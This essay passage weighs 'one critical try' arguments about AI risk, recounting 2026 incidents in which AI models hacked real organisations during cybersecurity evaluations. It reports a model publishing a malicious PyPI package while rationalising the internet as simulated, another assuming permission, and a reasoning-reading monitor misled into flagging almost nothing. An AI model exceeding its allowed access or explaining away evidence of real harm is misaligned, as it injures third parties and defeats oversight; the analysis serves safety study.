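The first critical try does not depend on that theory. Nobody can safely observe how a misaligned system behaves when it has the power to kill everyone, but experiments can examine how well lessons from one system carry over to another. Researchers could use one generation of models to predict faults in the next, publish the predictions and count how many came true. Success would not prove that the method would work on the first dangerous system, but frequent failures on small steps would be evidence that it would fail on a large one.

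### The argument over who had misread whom

In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky complained that many people in AI safety could not repeat his point about having only one attempt, let alone answer it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, then posted quotations from Christiano, Marks, Carlsmith and another researcher as examples of people missing it. A long argument followed in the comments.

Yudkowsky's defenders said he had questioned whether people would learn enough from weaker systems, not whether they could learn anything. One reader compared this to Alice asking whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover the rent. Bob would miss her point if he accused her of downplaying how selling paintings pays the rent.

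Another reader reread *AGI Ruin* and judged that only Christiano had misrepresented it, by mildly exaggerating. *AGI Ruin* does say that people can gather information from weaker systems, but it is extremely pessimistic about how useful that information will be. Critics who summarised it as saying that experiments teach nothing misstated its claim, though they were fairly close to its tone.

Marks settled part of the dispute by restating his view. He agreed that there would be critical tries, because each new level of capability brings some chance of an irreversible catastrophe. But he thought that preparation with weaker systems could substantially reduce that chance. Researchers could study how to align them, use them to do research and strengthen the world's defences. How much this helped would depend on how much time people had, whether they used it well, and how closely the weaker systems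 resembled the stronger ones. He concluded that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much preparation would reduce the risk, and that the essay had given him no reason to change his estimate.

Yudkowsky argues in his essay that the step from current AI to superintelligence will be far bigger than the step from a test chamber on Earth to space, and NASA still lost Mars Observer. That is a reason for concern, but nobody has a common scale for comparing the two steps. One reader replied that forecasters can usually learn something from similar past cases, so anyone who expects a completely new kind of difficulty needs to argue for it.

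Both sides also attributed their opponents' mistakes to bias. Yudkowsky wrote that his critics were driven to misinterpret him because the point was so devastating to their position, and called some of them "disaster monkeys". Barnett and his colleagues compared his methods to theology. Yudkowsky himself had advised, in his survey of biases, refuting people's factual errors before discussing their psychology, and the discussion became more useful when Marks did roughly that.

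Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested treating "first" and "critical" separately. "First" is a matter of degree. Launching a space capsule identical to ten that have already flown is hardly a first try, even if the astronauts are new. How critical a try is depends on what happens after a failure. Developers can make a try less of a first by testing the system beforehand in very similar conditions, and less critical by adding safeguards that would contain a failure.

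He also expects more than one such try, since each generation of AI systems may help to build the next. If two tries each had a one in three chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance that at least one failed would be

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56 per cent

If the same mistaken assumption would cause both failures, the chance would stay at one in three, and passing the first try would make the second safer. Kokotajlo gives reasons to doubt this, because a later system may have a different design and learn things that change its aims.

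### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies reported failures that both sides could test their views against. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations while the company was testing the models' hacking ability. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), OpenAI had revealed days earlier that its models had hacked another company. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

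In an assessment that September, Anthropic explained that each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. Each model was told there was no internet access, but someone had set up the test wrongly and left the connection open.

In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and waited for its target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package first. One leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

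Mythos 5's written reasoning kept calling the internet a simulation. At one point it noted signs that PyPI was real and wrote that attacking the real site would not be acceptable. It then concluded that the site was probably simulated and carried on. To find out whether it had really been fooled, Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the episode with changes:

| What the researchers did | What Mythos 5 did |
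|---|---|
| Showed it each piece of evidence separately | It judged 79% to come from real systems, though in the original run its reasoning had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions |
| Added signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan | It said far more often that the target might be real (88% of the time, up from 11%), but was about as likely to go on |
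| Told it outright that the target was on the public internet | It never used its original route, though 22% of the time it looked for a simulated one |
| Reminded it to stay within the limits of the task | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder had just arrived, and 40% if the reminder was three turns old |

The researchers concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue. When they asked soon after it committed to its plan, it admitted up to 88 per cent of the time that it might be affecting real systems, but by the time it published the package, it hardly ever did. They found no evidence that it was knowingly dishonest, but some of its answers contradicted one another, so not all of them could have been sincere.

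The other models made different mistakes. An unreleased research model carefully tested whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but when the researchers reran that moment, it usually kept going. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission.

### What each side can claim

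The incidents support Christiano and Marks in some respects. The failures were survivable, and the models did not try to hide what they had done, so the researchers could study the failures closely. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out better monitoring and more secure test environments. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. When the researchers gave a copy of Mythos 5 more training in respecting boundaries, its reasoning also became less biased. This is how developers normally make products safer.

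The case also fits Barnett and his colleagues' view that current failures look human rather than alien. People committed to a plan often explain away signs that it is wrong. Every model was still trying to complete its assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign of any other goal.

Yudkowsky can point out that Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed any problem this severe. The company had never run a hacking test that combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The tests that went wrong differed from the ones its models had passed mainly because of a mistaken network setting. If such a small change could expose a serious fault, a much larger change might expose a more serious one.

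The reported improvement is also less certain than it looks, because Anthropic measured it in simulations. The newer models did serious harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake, so the researchers don't know how often the same models would do such harm in real settings.

Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that behaves well in a test and badly when it has real power. Bob's problem appeared in reverse when Mythos 5 did real damage while describing its situation as a test. A simulation could even exaggerate the danger of the newer models, if they would have behaved better knowing that the harm was real. Either way, researchers can't simply infer how a system will behave in the world from how it behaves in a test, because its judgement of which one it is in affects what it does.

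The most useful evidence concerns how much carried over from earlier models. Anthropic had already seen milder versions of both faults, recklessness and biased reasoning. One earlier model had searched for users' login details without permission, and another had made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business. Researchers who studied those models could have predicted what kind of fault Mythos 5 would have, but apparently not how serious it would be. Greater capability need not be the reason it was more serious, since the test conditions had also changed, and Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 despite being more capable.

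None of these models could have taken over the world, so researchers cannot tell from the incidents whether the lessons will apply to a model that could. Anthropic calls the incidents "warning shots" and says nobody yet knows how to make extremely powerful models reliably aligned.

### How unbiased must alignment researchers be?

The answer depends heavily on how much carries over. In the invented example of a field with experiments, 200 of 1,000 conclusions started out wrong and experiments caught 95 per cent of the errors. Suppose that alignment researchers start with as many errors and test just as well, but that a share *s* of their errors has no visible effect until a system is dangerous. Their tests will then miss this share of all errors:

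s + 0.05 × (1 − s)

To end up with no more than 1 per cent of their conclusions wrong, they would have to make fewer errors in the first place:

| Errors that appear only in dangerous systems | Errors that the tests miss | Reduction needed in initial errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | None |
| 1% | 6% | 1.2-fold |
| 10% | 14.5% | 2.9-fold |
| 50% | 52.5% | 10.5-fold |

Marks would presumably choose a row near the top and Yudkowsky one near the bottom. Near the top, alignment researchers need to be only slightly better than other scientists, provided they run the tests and act on the results. In the third row, they would need nearly all of the threefold improvement that debiasing training might bring under very generous assumptions. In the last row, they would need far more improvement than any known training would bring. The 1 per cent target is also arbitrary, and would be far too lax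 if any one of the ten remaining errors could be fatal.

Even perfectly unbiased researchers might fail in the case described in the last row, since many of their errors would come from not knowing how more capable systems work. Yudkowsky does not expect better reasoning to make up for that missing knowledge. He thinks a competent engineer would recognise the project as hopeless at present and decline it.

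Kokotajlo lists optimism and groupthink among the reasons to expect failure, because companies want to believe that their own systems are safe. He would give people about a two in three chance of success if they had one critical try and the usual optimism. But he thinks failure is 80 to 90 per cent likely if the companies carry on as planned, and he blames competition between them more than optimism. These are rough guesses, but if he is right about the causes, less biased researchers would only partly reduce the risk, because their employers would still be afraid of falling behind.

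Anthropic's changing account of the incidents shows where bias might enter. In July it said that they looked more like operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that reading in September and admitted that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Anthropic blames its hurry to disclose the incidents. Hurry may fully explain the mistake, but the first reading was also more comfortable for the company. Anthropic used further experiments to correct it within two months, and has since agreed to an outside investigation by the research group METR.

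The other decision came earlier, when Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained one of them on impossible tasks, rewarding it for giving up rather than getting round a restriction. The version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment, though within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks this was a mistake that probably made the model's misbehaviour worse.

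An unbiased researcher might have made the same choice, since there was also weak evidence that the extra training made the model lazy. But the team would have done well to ask whether they would have dismissed such a small difference if it had favoured the less usable version. A team that made this mistake on a critical try could not correct it in a later model.

AI systems may also do much of the research. Kraus thinks that using AI to speed up alignment work may be the best reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it, partly because they think people cannot tell which of an AI's proposed solutions are right. If people rely on AI for this work, the AI's biases will matter as much as their own. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real. When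 the researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

The individual standard would then also have to apply to AI models that do research. Their bias is in one way easier to measure, because developers can return a model to the same moment hundreds of times and change one piece of evidence at a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, which nobody can do with a person. But the developers still have to think of the situations to test, and they had not thought of this one until after it happened.

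## What should be done if nobody can meet the standard?

People who work on one-shot problems will probably remain biased. Even under very generous assumptions, known training methods would cut their errors only to about a third, and a field with weak checks would need a larger reduction. A critic could conclude that the individual standard binds nobody, because people cannot have a duty to do the impossible. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can" and usually trace it to Immanuel Kant. For example, a bystander who can't swim has no duty to dive in after a drowning child.

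The objection that nobody can meet the standard applies to some uses of it but not to others. People might treat the standard as an ideal to approach, as a condition for being allowed to start a project, or as a reason to blame those who fall short.

### What "ought implies can" rules out

An ideal can be useful even if nobody reaches it. Rittel and Webber describe a planning system that would constantly look for new goals, forecast changes, simulate possible plans and correct its own errors. They call this system unattainable, though planners keep trying to get closer to it. A physicist can likewise aim at unbiased judgement without expecting to achieve it. But getting part of the way is not always an improvement, since people who learn a little about bias may use that knowledge only against their opponents.

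The standard also still applies as a condition for starting a project. An airline does not blame a pilot for losing their sight, but it will not let them fly. If nobody could see well enough to fly safely, the airline should ground its planes instead of making the eye test easier. Similarly, if no team can judge a one-shot project well enough to start it safely, the project should wait. This does not require anyone to do the impossible, because a team can nearly always choose not to start.

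Nuclear waste is an exception because leaving it where it is would also be a decision. The most that biased people can do there is choose the option that seems least likely to do serious harm and get the best checks available.

The standard fails only as a ground for blame. It would be unfair to blame researchers for biases that no known method removes, but they can still deserve blame for how they came to be making the decision. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (1984) imagined a man who promises to meet a friend at six and then goes to a cinema too far away to get back in time. Once he is there he can't keep his promise, but it seems odd to say that he no longer ought to. In experiments by Vladimir Chituc and colleagues (2016), people were more willing to say that someone ought to keep an impossible promise if that person was to blame for making it impossible. Researchers who misjudge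 a danger after refusing an outside review are in much the same position as the man in the cinema.

### Liability without blame

It would be unfair to use Rittel and Webber's claim that the planner "has no right to be wrong" as a ground for blame. As their own paper explains, planners can always find out more, and they stop because they have run out of time, money or patience, never because they have proved that the plan is right.

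Rittel and Webber write that planners are liable for the consequences of their actions, and people can be liable without being at fault. In 1860 a new reservoir at John Rylands's mill in Lancashire burst into disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Rylands had hired an engineer and contractors to build the reservoir and knew nothing about the shafts. The House of Lords ruled in 1868 that he had to pay anyway, because he had brought something dangerous on to his land for his own purposes. Someone had to bear the loss, and it was fairer for Rylands to bear it than for a neighbour who had not chosen the risk.

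The philosopher Richard Feldman (2000) gives another reason why inability is not always an excuse. Some duties come with a role, so teachers ought to explain things clearly even if they are bad at it. A teacher who can't may not deserve blame, but the school has a good reason to find someone else. If nobody can do what a role requires, a project that depends on that role probably should not go ahead.

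Liability is a weak safeguard for the worst one-shot problems, because a failure would leave nobody to sue or to pay. A company can therefore pursue a huge profit without worrying about having to compensate anyone for such a failure, so society has to set its conditions before the project starts.

### Declining the project

The simplest response is not to attempt the project. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky writes that the "zeroth skill of a wise engineer" is knowing which projects are so far beyond present understanding that they would certainly fail. A nuclear engineer will refuse to build a reactor in which plain water is the only means of absorbing neutrons, because water also helps the reaction along and boils away as the reactor heats up. An aerospace engineer will refuse to make a contagious virus that stops people ageing, even if the customer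 will pay for all of NASA's space-probe safety procedures. Those procedures help engineers deal with surprises in a design that already ought to work for well-understood reasons, and nobody has a good enough theory of ageing to produce such a design.

Knowing when to decline takes judgement, but it demands less than the individual standard, because someone can notice that a theory is missing without being able to supply it. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the American government on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. He argued that large programs become reliable only after people have used them in realistic conditions and fixed the faults, and that only a nuclear war would provide those conditions for this program. Parnas may have been biased about missile defence, but he had identified a missing test, and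 anyone could check whether he was right that it was missing.

His resignation did not stop the project. The rest of the panel agreed that the existing designs required the software to do too much, but thought a looser network of independent parts could work. The government spent about $30 billion on the programme by 1993 and never built the shield.

Careful engineers who decline can also leave the work to less careful engineers. Yudkowsky thinks this has already happened in AI, where he says a filter has kept people who understand the danger from becoming chief executives. To prevent this, the refusal has to persuade others or a rule has to bind everyone.

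In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when people disagree about what a powerful technology will do, they should give more weight to the prediction of disaster than to the prediction of success. He reasoned that evolution's small steps allow for many mistakes, but technology moves in large steps that leave little time to correct them. Jonas accepted that people may gamble with their own interests, and in extreme cases even with a nation's survival, to avert a great evil. He thought they had no right to risk humanity's existence on a project that would merely make life better.

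His rule is stricter than an expected-value threshold, which would allow a small enough risk for a large enough benefit. It also depends heavily on deciding which predictions are serious, since anyone can predict the end of the world.

### When refusing is also dangerous

Jonas's rule is a version of the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak form, under which governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Strong forms forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

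The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong one forbids everything, including doing nothing. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, and when a regulator delays a new drug, patients may die waiting for it. If every option risks serious harm, a rule against such risks gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. A nuclear accident is easier to picture than the many early deaths that coal smoke causes, and people tend to feel losses from a new technology more keenly than benefits they never received. The principle may therefore bring back the biases it was meant to guard against.

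The objection to Jonas's rule is much stronger when both choices carry the same kind of risk. Refusing a new drug may lead to deaths, but it cannot end the human species. If a project could end the species and abandoning it could not, Jonas's rule still clearly requires abandoning it. Sunstein himself supports a narrower principle against catastrophe, under which people who cannot assign probabilities may reasonably try to avoid the worst outcome, provided they also count the dangers and costs of the precautions.

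Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has applied an argument like Sunstein's to AI. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* as writing that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian countries. If they slow down more, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them.

Holding back carries a real danger that a rival will get ahead, but people can exaggerate that danger as easily as any other. Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead over China would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Chinese AI models have consistently scored below American ones over the past year, yet people keep describing China as about to catch up. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. A warning about the dangers of refusing a project therefore needs as much support as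 a warning about the project itself.

### Making mistakes reversible

People can sometimes change a project so that they can correct their mistakes, instead of abandoning it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials rarely know enough to compare every possible policy, and do better by making small changes to existing ones. They already know roughly what a small change will do, and can correct a mistake fairly quickly. Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering" for a similar reason. Reformers who change one institution at a time can compare the results with what they expected, but if they remake a whole society at once, they can't tell which change caused the trouble.

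David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. Nobody could reasonably have expected the commission to plan for the traffic and suburbs of the 1970s.

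Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem, and advised people to choose technologies whose faults they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, even if other technologies promised to perform better. Following his advice on one-shot problems would reduce the need for unbiased experts, because less would depend on their being right the first time. Similarly, a 2006 French law requires any deep repository for nuclear waste to remain reversible for at least 100 years, so that later generations can change the plan or take the waste out. But tunnels that people can use to retrieve the waste may also let in water or intruders. A century is also only a hundredth of the 10,000 years that American rules require a repository to last.

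Delay can also turn a bad project into a good one. Suppose a project has a 0.5 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, and the loss from failure would be 1,000 times the benefit of success, B. Starting it now would lose about four times B on average:

0.995B − 0.005 × 1,000B ≈ −4B

Suppose that waiting ten years would allow a test that detects 90 per cent of fatal flaws, and that the team would cancel the project if it found one. The chance of starting with a fatal flaw would then fall to 0.05 per cent, and the plan would gain about half of B:

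0.995B − 0.0005 × 1,000B ≈ 0.5B

A test would need to catch at least about 80 per cent of the flaws to be good enough, and waiting without a test would achieve nothing. Rittel and Webber also see some value in delay, writing that part of the art of dealing with wicked problems is "not knowing too early which type of solution to apply".

They are less enthusiastic about small steps. They argue that each wicked problem is a symptom of a larger one, so solving it at too low a level can make the larger problem harder to solve. An office that computerises its paperwork may save money, but the new system makes the existing organisation more expensive to change. The people who control the information gain power and may resist later reforms. People also tend to see problems at a level below their own. A police chief asked about the problems of the police, for example, will probably want better equipment.

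This is a good objection to a policy of small steps alone, but it does not make a large step safer. Rittel and Webber's own example of the freeway shows how hard a large step is to undo. Planners can still take small steps if they also check from time to time whether the steps are leading where they want to go, and avoid steps that would be hard to reverse.

A means of correcting mistakes can itself fail, as when a software update cut off contact with the Viking 1 lander. Yudkowsky compares such mechanisms to an aeroplane's wings, which hold it up but do not remove its weight. Being able to repair a space probe by radio made it much safer, but engineers still could not repair it by hand. A project's managers should therefore identify the mistakes that would disable their means of correction, and treat them as mistakes they have only one chance to avoid.

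### Accepting some failures

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought people were already too reluctant to make mistakes. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that societies become less safe when they forbid any trial without a guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Nobody can give such a guarantee, so the rule stops people from discovering things that would have protected them. An activity can also raise a risk briefly but lower it overall. Jogging raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over the whole week, so a rule against anything that can cause a heart attack would ban jogging and lead to more heart attacks.

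Wildavsky also distrusted attempts to predict each danger and prevent it. He pointed out that most predicted dangers never arrive, while the precautions use up money that people could have spent on something else. He preferred to build resilience, the ability to recover from harm that nobody expected. A rich country with good hospitals can cope with many kinds of accident, including ones its planners never imagined.

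The philosopher Robert Goodin had already made the opposing case in a 1980 article about nuclear power. He argued that people should rely on trial and error only when they have good reason to expect small errors and will notice them in time to correct them. A reactor accident could be huge, and cancers from leaking waste might not appear for decades. Wildavsky replied that Goodin was in effect asking for trial without error.

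Wildavsky's position is persuasive for drugs, bridges and most other technologies, because a failure harms some people and the rest can learn from it. It does not apply to a failure that rules out any further attempts. Resilience is no help after extinction, because nobody is left to recover, although it may stop a smaller disaster from becoming that severe.

Even then, everything depends on how much people learn from the trials that they survive. Suppose that each trial has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If people learn nothing from the safe ones, a series of 70 trials is slightly more likely than not to end in extinction, since 0.99⁷⁰ is about 49 per cent. If instead each safe trial teaches them enough to halve the risk of the next, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however long the series lasts:

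1% + ½% + ¼% + … < 2%

People rarely learn much from a trial in which nothing goes wrong. They learn more from small failures and near misses, so Wildavsky's approach works best where such warnings usually come before a disaster that kills everyone. But people also have to act on the warnings, and the Challenger's managers did not.

Wildavsky is still right that a society can be too cautious. A ban on all risky research could leave people without a vaccine or a way to deflect an asteroid. The sensible policy is to allow many small trials, including some that will fail, and apply Jonas's stricter rule only to those that could make further trials impossible. Those trials may be hard to identify beforehand, and a biased researcher is likely to classify their own project as one of the safer ones.

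### Limits on AI capability

A current proposal for AI combines elements of all three responses. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should continue to build more capable AI but limit how far it surpasses human abilities. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the limits could move as safeguards and human abilities improved, and the first would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor what a model does.

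OpenAI had already acted alone in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman and Brockman cite the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. They have a commercial interest in making their rivals stop too, but a company that pauses alone may indeed fall behind one that doesn't.

The idea came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had set it out eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts each word or piece of a word in text it has not seen, and Pachocki suggests basing the limits on this "and other measurements". He reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower when predictions are better. If he is using natural logarithms,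 as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct piece of text a probability of about 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

The model behind the original ChatGPT had a loss of about 0.99. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects equally important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests and the main methods of checking alignment to become less reliable.

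Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own losses, but thought that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not count what a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for doing tasks well. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures that he used for OpenAI's models. The capability score combines results from many tests, and a higher one is better:

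| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved enormously.

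Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss would be easy to game and would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what its developers wanted. Anthropic's larger pretrained models have recently scored better on automated tests of alignment than its smaller ones, so a limit on pretraining might hold back the better-behaved models. Kaplan admits that this evidence is hard to interpret, because models are also getting better at recognizing tests.

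Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and that companies' figures are hard to compare because they use different data. The comparison problem may be manageable. Microsoft has tested one of its models on OpenAI's data and reported a loss of 0.819, which is directly comparable because the two companies divide text into pieces the same way. Missing progress outside pretraining is a more serious problem, and it is a strong reason not to use loss alone.

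Kaplan would instead combine several checks, including tests of the finished model's abilities and of whether it can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors based inside the companies. He would also make a company wait before using a new model to help build its successor, so that researchers could study the new model first.

A pause has a problem similar to the one Rittel and Webber saw with small steps. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights Kaplan's point that companies held at a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding better ways to train models. When the limit rose, they might make a bigger jump than they would have made without it. Developers would need to improve their safeguards during the pause at least as quickly as their training methods.

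The safeguards are the least developed part of the plan. Pachocki's only example of a milestone is a successor to the present method of monitoring, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that his essay does not specify what developers would have to achieve, how it would be measured or who would check. Nobody knows where to put the first limit, either. Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so the companies could unknowingly set the limit beyond the dangerous point.

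Even a badly chosen limit could make the decision depend less on how unbiased a company's researchers are. Companies that write down beforehand what would count as an adequate safeguard will find it harder to lower the requirement when a valuable new model is waiting for release. But if each company judges for itself whether it has met the requirement, the people deciding will be those who gain the most from a favourable answer.
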